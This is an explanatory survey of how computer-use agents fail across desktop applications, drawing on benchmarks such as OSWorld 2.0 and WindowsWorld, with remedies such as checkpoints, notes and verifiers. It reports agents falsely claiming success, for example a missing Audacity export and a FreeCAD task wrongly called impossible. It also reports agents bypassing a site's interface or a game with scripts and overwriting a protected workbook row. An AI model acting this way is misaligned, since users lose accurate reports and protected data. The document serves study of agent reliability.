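OpenAI's rules for developers are more detailed. The user must take over to bypass a browser safety barrier, such as a warning about an insecure website. The agent must ask each time before deleting data, running newly downloaded software, changing the operating system's security settings or sending a message. Permission in the original request is enough for some other actions, including uploading files and accepting an "are you sure?" warning from a third party. If that permission is missing or unclear, the agent should ask just before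 acting.

These rules don't mention Protected View. The yellow bar on an expected download is closest to an "are you sure?" warning, so a user can avoid being asked about it by saying in the request that the agent may enable editing in the spreadsheet it exports. A red bar is closer to an unexpected warning, for which OpenAI advises stopping and asking. Turning off Protected View for all downloads resembles a change to security settings and should need separate approval.

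OpenAI wants the developer's program to enforce these rules, because a model's request to act isn't the user's permission. If a batch of actions includes a click that needs approval, the program should stop before that click. Scripts are harder to control because one script can perform many actions, so the developer has to build the checks into the tools the script uses. For the sales request, the program would let the agent prepare the spreadsheet and the email, then ask the user again before letting it send the email.

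## Which errors happen at the moment of switching programs?

Once the sales workbook is editable, the agent still has to bring in the figures from the website and later attach the workbook to an email. At each switch between programs, it can take the right action in the wrong window or a few seconds too early.

Shen and colleagues inspected OS-Omni trajectories and sorted the most frequent errors into four groups. In a visual grounding error, the agent clicks a control next to the right one or misreads a crowded screen. In a state-tracking error, it loses copied information between programs or forgets a file it had to produce. In a persistence error, the screen looks right but the saved file or record is wrong or missing. Platform and timing errors involve dialogs, slow-loading programs and skipped confirmations. A finer list of seven kinds of agent failure in an appendix adds, for example,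 text typed into the wrong field. The groups help sort the cases below, but neither list has counts, so they don't show which errors are most common.

### Opening the wrong program

An agent can open the wrong program when it switches. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which concerns a model that grades agents' actions, describes an agent that had to list the high-priority entries in an app called Tasks. The agent tried to open Tasks but gave the coordinates of the camera app, so the camera opened.

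The next screenshot would reveal this mistake, because a camera app looks nothing like a task list. Two open Excel windows are harder to tell apart. An agent that picks the wrong one from the taskbar sees a grid of numbers, as it expected, and has to read the file name in the title bar to notice the error.

*OSWorld 2.0* gives a rough idea of how often agents have grounding problems, meaning that they misread or mishandle what is on the screen. GPT-5.5 labeled 108 trajectories from each of four models and found these problems in 66 of MiniMax M3's, 57 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 50 of Claude Opus 4.7's and 22 of its own. The label covers problems anywhere in a task, so most of them may have nothing to do with switching programs. GPT-5.5's count is low partly because it made meaningful use of the visible interface in only 29 trajectories, which gave it fewer chances to misclick.

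### Pasting into the wrong window

A paste command, like typed text, goes to whichever window has the focus. In one WindowsWorld trajectory, an agent copied data from Excel and tried to switch to Word, but Excel kept the focus, so the agent pasted the data back into the source spreadsheet. Li and colleagues blame unstable focus management and note that the agent didn't confirm which window was active before pasting.

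The Word document is now missing its data, and the spreadsheet may be damaged too. If the agent selected other cells after copying, the paste overwrites them, and saving the workbook makes the damage permanent. If the original cells are still selected, the paste replaces them with identical content, so an agent that glances at the spreadsheet may conclude that nothing went wrong.

The agent would have caught the error if it had taken a screenshot between the switch and the paste. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) instructs agents to end a batch of actions whenever a window or dialog opens, closes, moves or switches, and to plan the next actions from the new screenshot. It also instructs them to verify a program's window before sending it any input. An agent that follows these rules can copy and switch in one batch, but has to look at the screen before pasting. This adds one step per handoff.

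After pasting, the agent should check the destination. In this case it would have found no new data in Word, gone back to Excel and pressed Ctrl+Z to undo the paste.

*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, attributes 44 of GPT-5's 597 failures (7.4%) to coordination between programs, and 209 of 3,489 failures (6.0%) across all the models. One command was to copy a chart from Excel and paste it into Word. Agents often completed only half of this. Some copied the chart but never switched to Word, and others pasted it in the wrong place.

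These percentages are shares of all failures, including those on commands that needed only one program, so they don't give the chance that a switch will fail. If few commands involved a second program, a 7.4% share could mean that agents failed most of those commands.

The same study describes agents losing their place within a program. After creating a new sheet, one agent had to return to the previous tab but couldn't identify which sheet had been active. Similar failures followed pop-ups and secondary windows. An agent that dismisses an update notice during the sales task should therefore check that it is in the right workbook and on the right sheet.

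### Typing that comes out as different text

People often type Chinese in Pinyin, which spells the sounds in Latin letters, and a program called an input method converts the letters into Chinese characters. WindowsWorld's agents mostly control the keyboard through PyAutoGUI, a software library that sends separate key presses instead of inserting finished text. If a Chinese input method is active, it treats those key presses as Pinyin.

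Li and colleagues found that intercepted keystrokes can garble text and trigger system shortcuts, so that the agent fails to open the file it needs. In one of their two example tasks, the agent had to open a workbook named "预算预测.xlsx" ("budget forecast") and calculate an average salary. In the other, it had to write a Python program that reads data files, and some of the words in the code came out in Chinese. The Python example shows that text in Latin letters can be garbled too, although the researchers describe the problem as one with non-English characters.

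This error often appears during a handoff because that is when an agent types file names. Windows can also be set to keep a separate input method for each app window, so text that came out correctly in the browser can come out wrong in Excel.

A garbled file name in an "Open" dialog usually produces an error message, which the agent can read. But in a "Save As" dialog, the program may accept the garbled name and create the file. The agent then can't find the file under the expected name when it tries to attach it to an email. Taking a screenshot after typing the name, but before pressing Enter, would let the agent catch both mistakes.

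An agent can often avoid typing the name by double-clicking the file in its folder. It can also switch to an English input method before typing English text or code. Pasting the name would bypass the input method, but the agent first needs a way to put the text on the clipboard, and OS-Omni's instructions for desktop agents prohibit using code for that.

### Doing something twice or leaving it out

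In OS-Omni's simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In its simulated travel service, another agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one trip and omitted another. The total was still correct, so counting the confirmations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Both errors happened within one app, so neither is a failed switch. But an agent can easily make the same mistake when it leaves a program and comes back. Suppose it sends the sales email, goes back to the spreadsheet to check a figure, and returns to the mail program. If it no longer has a record of sending the message, it may send it again. By default, OS-Omni's agents receive the current screenshot and the three most recent steps, so they can quickly lose the record of an earlier action.

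The bank agent could have avoided the second transfer by checking the transaction list first. For the bookings, the agent needed to compare each confirmed trip with the user's request. In the sales task, it needed to check the "Sent" folder before resending the message.

Agents also commonly forget a destination. Shen and colleagues found that agents on cross-application tasks often complete a plausible intermediate action but leave a calendar event or follow-up message missing or inconsistent. An agent can guard against this by listing every file, record and message the user asked for at the start, then opening each one before it stops. OS-Omni's evaluators similarly check every required destination and give no credit for a handoff alone.

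### Stopping before the file exists

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of a missing output. The agent had a 12-second recording open in the audio editor Audacity. It had to add labels named "intro", "main" and "outro" at zero, four and eight seconds, save the project, and export the labels to a text file, podcast_labels.txt. It created all three labels correctly, used an export dialog and reported that it was done, but the text file didn't exist.

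A dialog closes whether the program saves the file or the user cancels, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the file was saved. The agent could have opened the destination folder in a file manager and looked for podcast_labels.txt. Opening the file would have been a better check, because an export can produce an empty or incomplete file.

This task involved only Audacity, but people usually export a file to use it somewhere else. If the agent had then tried to attach the labels to an email, it would probably have discovered that they were missing. But if the folder already contains an older file with the same name, the agent can attach that one without noticing that the new export failed, unless it checks the modification time.

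It isn't clear how often missing files cause failures. Zhou and colleagues manually classified 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4. They attributed 61.3% to problems carrying out a sequence of operations and 38.7% to problems finding or navigating to the right control. They identified poor self-checking as a third type of error, but counted each case under whichever of the other two accompanied it, so the totals have no separate category for the Audacity failure.

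*OSWorld 2.0* has a separate label for stopping too early or wrongly reporting success. It applied to 75.0% to 83.3% of trajectories, depending on the model. The definition is broad and includes stopping with important work unfinished, with doubts unresolved, or without enough checking. It would cover both an unsaved file and a saved report with an unchecked total.

More detailed instructions may not help much. Zhou and colleagues rewrote 176 tasks to include menu paths, dialog confirmations, and steps for saving and exporting. GPT-5.4 completed one more task, raising its completion rate from 59.7% to 60.2%, and its average time per attempt fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The published example of a rewritten task includes steps for saving the work but not for inspecting the saved file, so the experiment leaves open whether requiring a final check would help.

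### Acting too soon or on an old screenshot

A program may show its window before it can respond to clicks. In another example from *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, an agent clicked while the interface was still loading, and the system ignored the click. If the agent doesn't check the result, it carries on as though the click had worked.

Typing without checking which window has focus is particularly risky during a switch. If the agent launches the mail program and immediately types the recipient's address, the address may end up in a spreadsheet cell. A dialog can also open at that moment and receive the keystrokes instead, a failure included in Shen and colleagues' appendix.

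Many set-ups handle delays with fixed pauses. *OSWorld 2.0* waits three seconds after each action, and OS-Omni suggests pauses of about half a second between actions in a batch. A fixed pause can be too short for a slow program, and it wastes time with a fast one. *Hybrid Computer Use* tells agents to wait for a known state, such as a particular window or piece of text. For the email, the agent would wait until the "To" field appears and then click it before typing.

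Sometimes a program's window never appears, however long the agent waits. On Linux, some agents' command-line tools end every process a command started as soon as the command returns, so a desktop program launched this way can close before it shows a window. If the wait runs out, the agent should check whether the program is still running and, if necessary, launch it another way.

*OSWorld 2.0*'s Task 052 is a more difficult timing problem. The user wants to book a Deluxe Suite at the Paris hotel Le Meurice through a simulated travel website. A pop-up offering $88 off covers part of the search results and keeps moving. In three successive screenshots, it appears in the upper right, the lower left and the middle right. The agent locates the close button in each screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

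Li and colleagues' measurements for WindowsWorld show how long this delay can be. When the models were given only screenshots, their average time per step ranged from 5.7 seconds for Qwen3-VL-Plus to 20.8 seconds for GPT-5.2. Thinking longer about where to click can make a model more likely to miss, because the pop-up has more time to move.

*OSWorld 2.0* describes this as a structural limitation that no amount of additional reasoning can overcome. That is too strong as a prediction about whether agents can finish the task, since Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout, and GPT-5.5 did so by bypassing the website's interface. The limitation applies to clicking a position in an old screenshot. If an agent can identify the close button by its label or internal reference, the computer can find the button's current position when it performs the click.

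Six of the benchmark's tasks involve a screen that changes continuously. GPT-5.5 completed half of them, Opus 4.7 a third, and Sonnet 4.6 none. These scores reflect more than reaction time, since GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game by running a script that read the picture and pressed the keys.

Ordinary work can produce the same error seen in Task 052, even though that task takes place on one website and few office programs have buttons that drift around the screen. While the agent is deciding where to click in Excel, a notification can cover the button or a slow-loading program can open its window on top. A screenshot after the click would show what the agent hit, but some clicks are hard to undo. Before sending a message or deleting a file, the agent should take a fresh screenshot and act on it as quickly as possible.

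### Where attempts first fail

The cases above show how switching errors happen but not how often they stop an agent. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They divide each task into checkpoints, which are required intermediate results such as an open file or a saved document. For feasible WindowsWorld tasks that involve several programs, they report the first checkpoint each attempt missed. The agents worked from screenshots alone, and two used Agent S3, a framework that breaks a task into smaller parts.

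| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.2% | 22.4% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.1% | 26.2% | 21.5% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Agent S3 with Gemini 3 Flash | 29.2% | 27.7% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 10.1% |
| Agent S3 with Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.8% | 32.3% | 16.2% | 5.4% | 11.6% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, presumably because some attempts missed no checkpoint. Gemini 3 Pro missed the first or second checkpoint in 61.6% of its attempts. Li and colleagues conclude that agents typically run into trouble at the start of cross-application tasks.

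That is true of the totals, but they don't show that the beginning is the hardest part, because every attempt faces the first checkpoint and only the more successful ones get past it. Of the Gemini 3 Pro attempts that passed the first checkpoint, about 37% failed at the second, and about 52% of those that passed both failed at the third. For Gemini 3 Flash, the failure rates among attempts that reached each of the first three checkpoints were 23%, 34% and 42%. The risk of failure rose through at least the third checkpoint.

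An early failure may also have nothing to do with moving information between programs. In one task, the agent has to crop a logo in Paint and email it. The checkpoints are an open image, a square image, a saved copy called logo_cropped.png, and an email with the copy attached. The agent needs the mail program only for the last one. An agent that misses the first checkpoint may have mistyped the file name, clicked the wrong icon or failed to wait for Paint to load.

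An agent could also fail the third checkpoint by saving a correct image under another name, because the task's instruction doesn't mention the name logo_cropped.png. The AI model that judged the checkpoints also sometimes overlooked a result once the agent had minimized or switched the window. Some of the failures in the table may therefore be scoring errors, and these errors could be more common around a switch.

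Mac tasks pose the same difficulty. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of 4.1 checkpoints for each of 140 multi-application tasks. It labels every checkpoint with one of five capabilities, such as file operations or correct content, but switching programs is not one of them. One task asks the agent to create a calendar and add three events. A score of 0.75 can mean that one event is missing, but it doesn't show whether the agent typed the event into the wrong window, failed to save it or never tried to add it.

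Someone has to read the trajectory to find the cause. In the OS-Omni runs they inspected, Shen and colleagues recorded the first step where the agent departed from a plausible solution. In the Excel example, that step would be the failed switch to Word, which came before the misplaced paste and well before anyone could see that the Word document was incomplete.

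## Why do agents lose information that is spread over several programs?

An agent can click correctly in every program and still produce the wrong result because it forgot a detail from an earlier program or missed a message that changed the task. Two tasks from *OSWorld 2.0* show how this happens: the expense claim mentioned earlier and a purchase order whose rules change while the agent is working.

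### An expense claim

In Task 008, the user attended NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and gave a talk at Stanford. The agent has to claim back the registration fee, flights and lodging through a simulated expense website called ExpenseFlow. The instruction lists where to look for the amounts but doesn't include them.

*OSWorld 2.0* follows one attempt step by step. The agent came across the main facts in this order:

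| Step | Fact | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Account code for each type of expense, and rules for attachments | Guide open in LibreOffice Writer |
| 97 | San Diego lodging, $1,230.62 | Email receipt |
| 102 | Menlo Park lodging, $2,353.99 | Email receipt |
| 139 | Employee number and cost center | Earlier expense report |
| 249 | Matching charges for flights and lodging | Bank website |

The agent was filling in the first page of the new claim at step 290, about 280 steps after it read the account codes. Some of the facts also took careful reading. The agent had to pick out the total from the Menlo Park receipt, which first lists $461.50 a night for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes.

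It got most of this right. The submitted claim had five expense lines and three attached documents, and it scored 0.76 out of 1. The remaining errors were a wrong location for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments.

The receipts named both cities, so the agent had seen where the user stayed. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes such errors to the agent losing precise details as it moves between applications. But the published account doesn't show the step where the location went wrong, and the agent could have made the same mistake by misreading the guide's allowance rules at the start.

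The images probably went missing at step 274, when the agent ran a script to put screenshots of the evidence into three documents. Opening those documents and comparing them with the guide could have revealed the gap. But the agent didn't submit the claim until step 492 of a maximum of 500, which left almost no steps for this check.

The late email that can change this claim doesn't appear in the step-by-step account, so it isn't clear whether the agent noticed it. An agent that has already collected the receipts has little reason to return to the inbox unless it routinely checks for new mail before submitting.

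### A purchase order

Late messages matter more in Task 035. An accountant asks the agent to fill in the month's purchase order form, a workbook that already contains each team's requests. The manager has posted the rules, including budget limits, approved vendors and several exceptions, in a team chat and has clarified some requests in direct messages. The agent has to work out which purchases to approve.

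Then, while the agent is reading a direct message about one request, Sarah, the manager, reverses her earlier decision on a camera for the marketing team. She later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved hardware vendor to CenTech Solutions. The approval for Emily's Salesforce purchase also arrives late.

The browser's notifications show only the first words of each message, in a corner of the screen. The agent has to open the chat to read the rest, then recheck its earlier decisions. If it has already approved a $900 monitor from the old vendor and rejected a $1,500 laptop from CenTech, the correction makes both decisions wrong. An agent that applies the new rules only to the remaining requests leaves both errors in the form.

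GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 directly edited the XML text files that make up the Excel workbook and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed the Salesforce approval. MiniMax M3 made both mistakes and also listed rejected requests.

Comparing the finished workbook with the original would reveal the row that GPT-5.5 overwrote. Opus 4.7's error is harder to find in the workbook, because a purchase that the agent never entered leaves no visible gap. To find it, someone has to compare the approvals in the chat with the form.

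### How facts go missing

Agents sometimes lose facts that the user stated outright, such as a required file format or a naming rule. *OSWorld 2.0* uses one behavior label for attempts that lose such constraints or otherwise drift from the goal. The label applied to 41.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, 48.1% of GPT-5.5's, 53.7% of Opus 4.7's and 81.5% of MiniMax M3's. It also covers work on the wrong file, so dropped constraints explain only part of these figures.

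Other facts arrive while the agent is working. In Task 035, the failing agent treated chat messages as irrelevant and kept following the rules it had already read. The same could happen in the sales task if a colleague emailed a corrected February figure after the agent had copied the old one.

Sometimes the agent needs a fact that isn't on the computer and has to ask the user for it. One agent did so in the visa application described earlier, but in weaker attempts at the same task, agents submitted an incomplete application. If an agent guesses, it avoids interrupting the user, but the user may not learn that anything was missing until someone rejects the application.

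Agents can also lose facts from their own record. Over hundreds of steps, they often keep only compressed reasoning, a short summary of earlier work, instead of the original screens. A summary such as "checked the hotel receipts against the bank" may be true, but it leaves out the amounts, dates and cities. The agent could reopen the receipts, but only if it realizes that it needs them. *MementoGUI* (2026) describes similar forgetting on OSWorld and WebArena, where success rates fall sharply as tasks get longer.

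A check before submission could catch many of these errors, but agents often treat submitting the form as proof that it is right. Noticing a problem doesn't always lead an agent to fix it. In Task 035, once an early decision had become part of the agent's plan, the agent often didn't fully correct it in response to later evidence.

*OSWorld 2.0* also lists problems that better record-keeping won't fix, such as slow reactions, as with the moving pop-up, and gaps in specialist knowledge. In one task, an agent modeled a support bracket from an engineering drawing, and the result looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.

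### How common these problems are

*OSWorld 2.0* tags each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains. A task can have several tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Phenomenon | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Reconcile facts from several independent sources | 46 (42.6%) |
| Visual-spatial precision | Place, align or time something exactly | 45 (41.7%) |
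| Implicit-state inference | Find a fact that has no single obvious source | 43 (39.8%) |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep many rows, records or events correct | 43 (39.8%) |
| Conflict disambiguation | Decide which contradictory source to follow | 39 (36.1%) |
| Multimodal editing | Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 (27.8%) |
| Tutorial following | Apply a guide, a video or earlier work | 22 (20.4%) |
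| Dynamic environment | Revise the plan when new information arrives | 10 (9.3%) |
| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps changing | 6 (5.6%) |
| Proactive interaction | Notice a problem and ask the user | 6 (5.6%) |

A tag alone doesn't explain a failure. An agent might fail a task tagged "dynamic environment" because it couldn't open the form, long before any new message mattered. The researchers therefore went through the attempts of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each combination of attempt and tag one of three labels:

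- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly through a reasonable workaround.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut around it.

MiniMax M3's purchase order counts as Blocked for "dynamic environment". Another task counts as Handled for cross-source reasoning, because GPT-5.5 compared a schedule from email attachments with the user's calendar, added the required events and removed only the personal events that clashed with them. GPT-5.5's script for the Chrome dinosaur game counts as Untested, because the script, rather than the model, reacted to the game.

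*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest at hidden state, meaning facts they have to recover, keep track of and update for themselves. It names implicit-state inference, multi-item tracking, conflict disambiguation and dynamic environments as the lowest-scoring phenomena. The benchmark's raw scores don't support that ranking. Opus 4.7's average partial score was 52.5% on multi-item tasks but 43.2% on tutorial tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 51.4% on tasks with conflicting sources and 37.5% on tutorial tasks. Each model completed three of the ten dynamic tasks, about twice its overall completion rate.

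The claim that agents are especially weak at tracking hidden state therefore depends on the Blocked labels. These labels suit the question better than raw scores because they separate failures caused by a difficulty from failures that merely occurred in a task with that difficulty. Tasks 008 and 035 show that agents lose track of hidden state, but whether they do so more often than they fail at, say, following a video tutorial remains uncertain.

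The researchers also sorted five-step stretches of each attempt by type of activity to measure how agents spend their effort. Reading the screen took 15.5% of the effort, working out how tools behave 13.8%, extracting information 12.8%, carrying out actions 10.1% and verification 9.8%. Error recovery and repair together took less than 7% for every model.

Between 84.3% and 95.4% of attempts, depending on the model, received another label, for a final result that is plausible or partly complete but fails to meet the exact requirements. Most attempts therefore ended with something left to repair, which makes the small share for repairs a problem. Agents may have missed these errors, or noticed them and moved on.

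GPT-5.5 assigned the behavior labels from structured reports on each attempt, and people then verified them. The behavior profiles come from one run per model, so a second run could shift the percentages. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore describes the differences between models without claiming that one style of working causes better results.

### Keeping the right part of the history

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, tested letting agents keep every screenshot as a remedy for forgetting what they saw. They used Claude Opus 5 on the 93 multi-application tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Their full system keeps only the last three screenshots. Before every action, it also repeats a short task briefing and shows how many actions remain. Other reminders warn of unsaved work and repeated failures.

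The full system scored 89.5%. Without the briefing and reminders, the agent scored 84.0% when it kept every screenshot and 82.9% when it kept only the latest. Yu and colleagues explain that an agent with one screenshot can no longer see the source once it looks at the destination, while an agent with all of them has to work out which ones show the current state. Three screenshots are enough to keep both windows in view.

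This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Both reduced versions changed the number of screenshots and removed the reminders, so the gain of 5.5 to 6.6 percentage points can only be attributed to the combination. Each reduced version also ran only once.

Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026), in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, compared several ways of shortening the history on 40 tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*, all with Opus 4.7:

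| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual history | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| A sliding window of recent history | 15.0% | 37.4% |
| A general summary | 15.0% | 44.9% |
| A summary written on CarryOn's principles | 20.0% | 50.9% |
| CarryOn's records | 22.5% | 55.9% |

The sliding window lowered the partial score by almost 13 points, which is good evidence that agents need facts from much earlier in the task. General summaries preserved more but still did worse than the usual history.

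CarryOn organizes the record around results instead of retelling what the agent did. It keeps references to documents and other work products, findings with their sources, and the state of applications, along with the conditions for using each one. It stores unfinished work and constraints separately and keeps the latest steps in full. For the sales task, the record might contain the February figure, its source page, and the name of the workbook, with a note that the agent still has to save it.

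On all 108 tasks, CarryOn raised the number completed from 17 to 21 and the average partial score from 43.9% to 49.7%. Four more tasks is a small gain, and in the 40-task comparison CarryOn completed no more tasks than the unmodified agent. The saving is clearer, as the average cost per task fell from $36.83 to $23.62.

### Notes that record what is finished

An agent can also write down important facts when it finds them. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a note tool with separate types for facts, constraints, decisions and unfinished work. In its example, the agent notes an overdue total from a workbook and later uses it in a report. A new note can replace an outdated one, so in Task 035 the agent could replace the $1,000 limit with the $2,000 one. It would still have to revisit the purchases it had judged under the old limit.

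If an agent's notes record only what to do, it can't tell from them how much it has already done. In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a phone agent to delete three expenses from a list with many similar entries. With plain notes, the agent deleted some of them, then kept searching places it had already covered until it reached the 100-step limit. With notes that marked each expense as remaining, finished or skipped, the same agent framework completed the task in 31 steps.

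The results beyond this example are modest. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to keep such notes and tested it on 96 phone tasks, 94% of which involve at least two apps. It completed five, while the strongest comparable model completed two. Liu's model had also received extra training, so the notes may not explain the whole difference.

### Checking the result

Yu and colleagues also tested checks after every action. Their system reports whether an action went through, and after a successful click or keystroke it returns a new picture of the window. Removing these checks lowered the score by two points on 49 single-program tasks, but neither failure came from a missing check. In the image editor GIMP, removing them led the agent to ask to see the screen 195 times, up from 61, and raised the estimated cost by 57%. The checks therefore reduced the cost, with no clear effect on accuracy.

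A check on the whole task is closer to what the expense claim needed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes a verifier, a model that must judge the task complete before the agent can stop. The paper cites work by Cui and colleagues, who let a verifier inspect the computer with read-only commands. This raised the verifier's accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%, although it would still misjudge about one attempt in fourteen.

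*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines outside checking with a written record. A manager model keeps a list of requirements, files and facts and assigns one part of the task at a time. A second model carries out each part from a fresh start. A third, the auditor, inspects the result without seeing the second model's reasoning and is not allowed to change the work. The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

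With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised completion on *OSWorld 2.0* from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. With Opus 4.7, completion rose from 20.0% to 34.3%. Ma and colleagues report that result for a 34-task subset, but the percentages fit seven and twelve tasks out of 35. These are the largest completion gains of any remedy tested on this benchmark. The Qwen gain can't all be credited to the auditor, because the tools changed too. The new system had separate models for the interface and the command line, while the 2.8% comes from the benchmark's standard runs with one action per step.

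An agent also needs to know the right rule to check its work. In one test by Yu and colleagues, the user wanted uppercase text in a LibreOffice document converted to lowercase. The correct version had every letter in lowercase, but the agent converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, then inspected the saved file and confirmed the change. In Task 035, an auditor that still had the $1,000 limit would also approve the wrong purchases, so it should reopen the chat before looking at the form.

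## Do agents do better when they work on files directly instead of through windows?

An agent can change a spreadsheet by running a short program on the file instead of clicking through Excel. This avoids errors such as pasting into the wrong window or clicking too early. Working on the file directly tends to be faster and more exact when the file contains everything the task requires. It often fails when the result depends on how an application behaves or on a rule that appears only on the screen. The benefit varies a lot between models.

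An agent has three main alternatives to clicking. It can write code that edits the file. It can run a program's own commands, such as the LibreOffice command that converts a spreadsheet to PDF without opening a window. Or it can call tools, which are actions, such as "create a sheet", that a developer has prepared for it. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software and data. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps by clicking and one with a tool.

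### Moving one table both ways

Suppose the user has downloaded the sales workbook and wants its table in a Word report. An agent that works by clicking opens both files, copies the table, switches to Word, clicks where the table belongs, pastes it and saves. A script can read the cells from the workbook, add a table to the report and save it without opening either program.

| Part of the job | What can go wrong by clicking | What can go wrong with a script |
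|---|---|---|
| Finding the table | The agent selects too few rows | The script includes rows that a filter hides on the screen |
| Carrying the values | The copy fails and the clipboard still holds older content | 12.5% arrives as 0.125, or a formula arrives instead of its result |
| Placing the table | The agent pastes into the wrong window or paragraph | The table lands at the end of the report in a different style |
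| Saving | The agent never saves the report | A program that has the report open blocks the change or keeps the old version |

The formula problem occurs because common code libraries for workbooks don't calculate formulas. They return either the formula or the last result Excel saved. If a script corrects February's figure and then reads the quarterly total, it may get the old total or none at all. Excel would have updated the total immediately.

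Either route is reasonable for one small table, but the script is far better for fifty workbooks because it can repeat the same steps without misclicking. The agent still has to open the finished report, since the script doesn't show the page.

Tools can help with small jobs too. Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to copy a "Revenue" column and its heading to a new sheet in LibreOffice. With tools, the agent created the sheet, copied the column and switched to the new sheet to check it. Without them, it failed to select the column.

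### The same 440 tasks by clicking and by command

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. They rewrote existing tasks to describe only the desired result, removed those that depended on one interface, and added others to balance the set. Both groups of agents started from the same files, and the same evaluators scored their work.

One group worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard and could not open a terminal. The other used CLI-Anything, a project that packages the functions of desktop programs as commands. These agents could read files freely but could change them only through the packaged commands or commands that the package recommended. They were not allowed to write a script to edit a workbook, so the study doesn't test the script in the example above.

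The researchers tested three models both ways, and all three completed far more tasks by clicking than by using commands. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% by clicking and 24.3% with commands, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% and 24.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.1% and 25.2%. Three other models only clicked: Kimi-K2.6 (38.6%), EvoCUA-32B (23.9%) and Qwen3.5-27B (19.3%). GPT-5.5 used only commands and completed 48.2%, the best result for that approach. It averaged 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for GPT-5.4 by clicking.

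Missing commands explain much of the gap. The packaged commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of the results that the evaluators checked for. The researchers had GPT-5.5 extend the commands to cover all of these results, and its completion rate on the same tasks rose to 69.3%.

| Type of task | GPT-5.4, clicking | GPT-5.5, original commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
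| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| All 12 types | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the 69.3% is an upper bound because GPT-5.5 used the evaluators' code to decide what to repair. An ordinary developer doesn't know in advance exactly which functions a user will need.

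After the repairs, the number of completed tasks fell by two for spreadsheets and three for documents. These drops are small enough that they may be chance, but they suggest that missing commands weren't the main obstacle in office work. Clicking still did better on spreadsheets and slightly worse on documents.

Commands work well when the result is a list of objects and connections. One task asked for a four-page diagram in draw.io with named pages, labeled shapes and arrows. Every command-line agent finished it, because the package had direct commands for adding pages and shapes. Every clicking agent failed, and the ones the paper describes ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The opposite happened when the task was to add four chapter labels to an Audacity recording. Audacity's menus make this simple, but the packaged commands didn't reliably save the labels in the project.

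### When a command-line tool gets the program wrong

The researchers also read 80 failed command-line attempts by GPT-5.5 and attributed 93.8% of them to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. The 80 clicking failures described earlier came from difficulty finding controls and carrying out long sequences of actions.

In one command-line failure, the agent had to rename four object labels in a file from FreeCAD, a program for designing 3D parts. The packaged tool tried to read the file as text in its own project format and stopped with an error. The agent found no other command for changing the labels and reported that the task was impossible. The file was fine, and a person could have changed the labels in FreeCAD's window.

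An agent can also fail without getting an error message. In another task, the agent had to set Audacity's default sample format to 32-bit float. The packaged commands didn't cover Audacity's preferences, so the agent guessed which entry controlled the setting. It chose a plausible name, "DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice", and set the right value. Audacity would have ignored the change because it stores the preference under "Quality/DefaultSampleFormat", which stayed unchanged. Opening the preferences window would have exposed the mistake.

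Programs also fill in details that an agent working by command has to supply itself. When someone adds a sphere in FreeCAD's window, the program gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the user can then change the visible label. The command-line agent was asked to add a sphere labeled "Planet" and used "Planet" as the internal name too. Every check on the sphere failed because the evaluator looked for an object named "Sphere". This is partly a problem with the task, because the internal name wasn't in the instruction. But another file or script that refers to the object as "Sphere" would also fail to find it.

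Developers can reduce these problems by building better commands. *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses the commands a desktop program already has and generates new ones when needed. Someone still has to check that the generated commands do what the program itself would do.

### When agents can write any code they like

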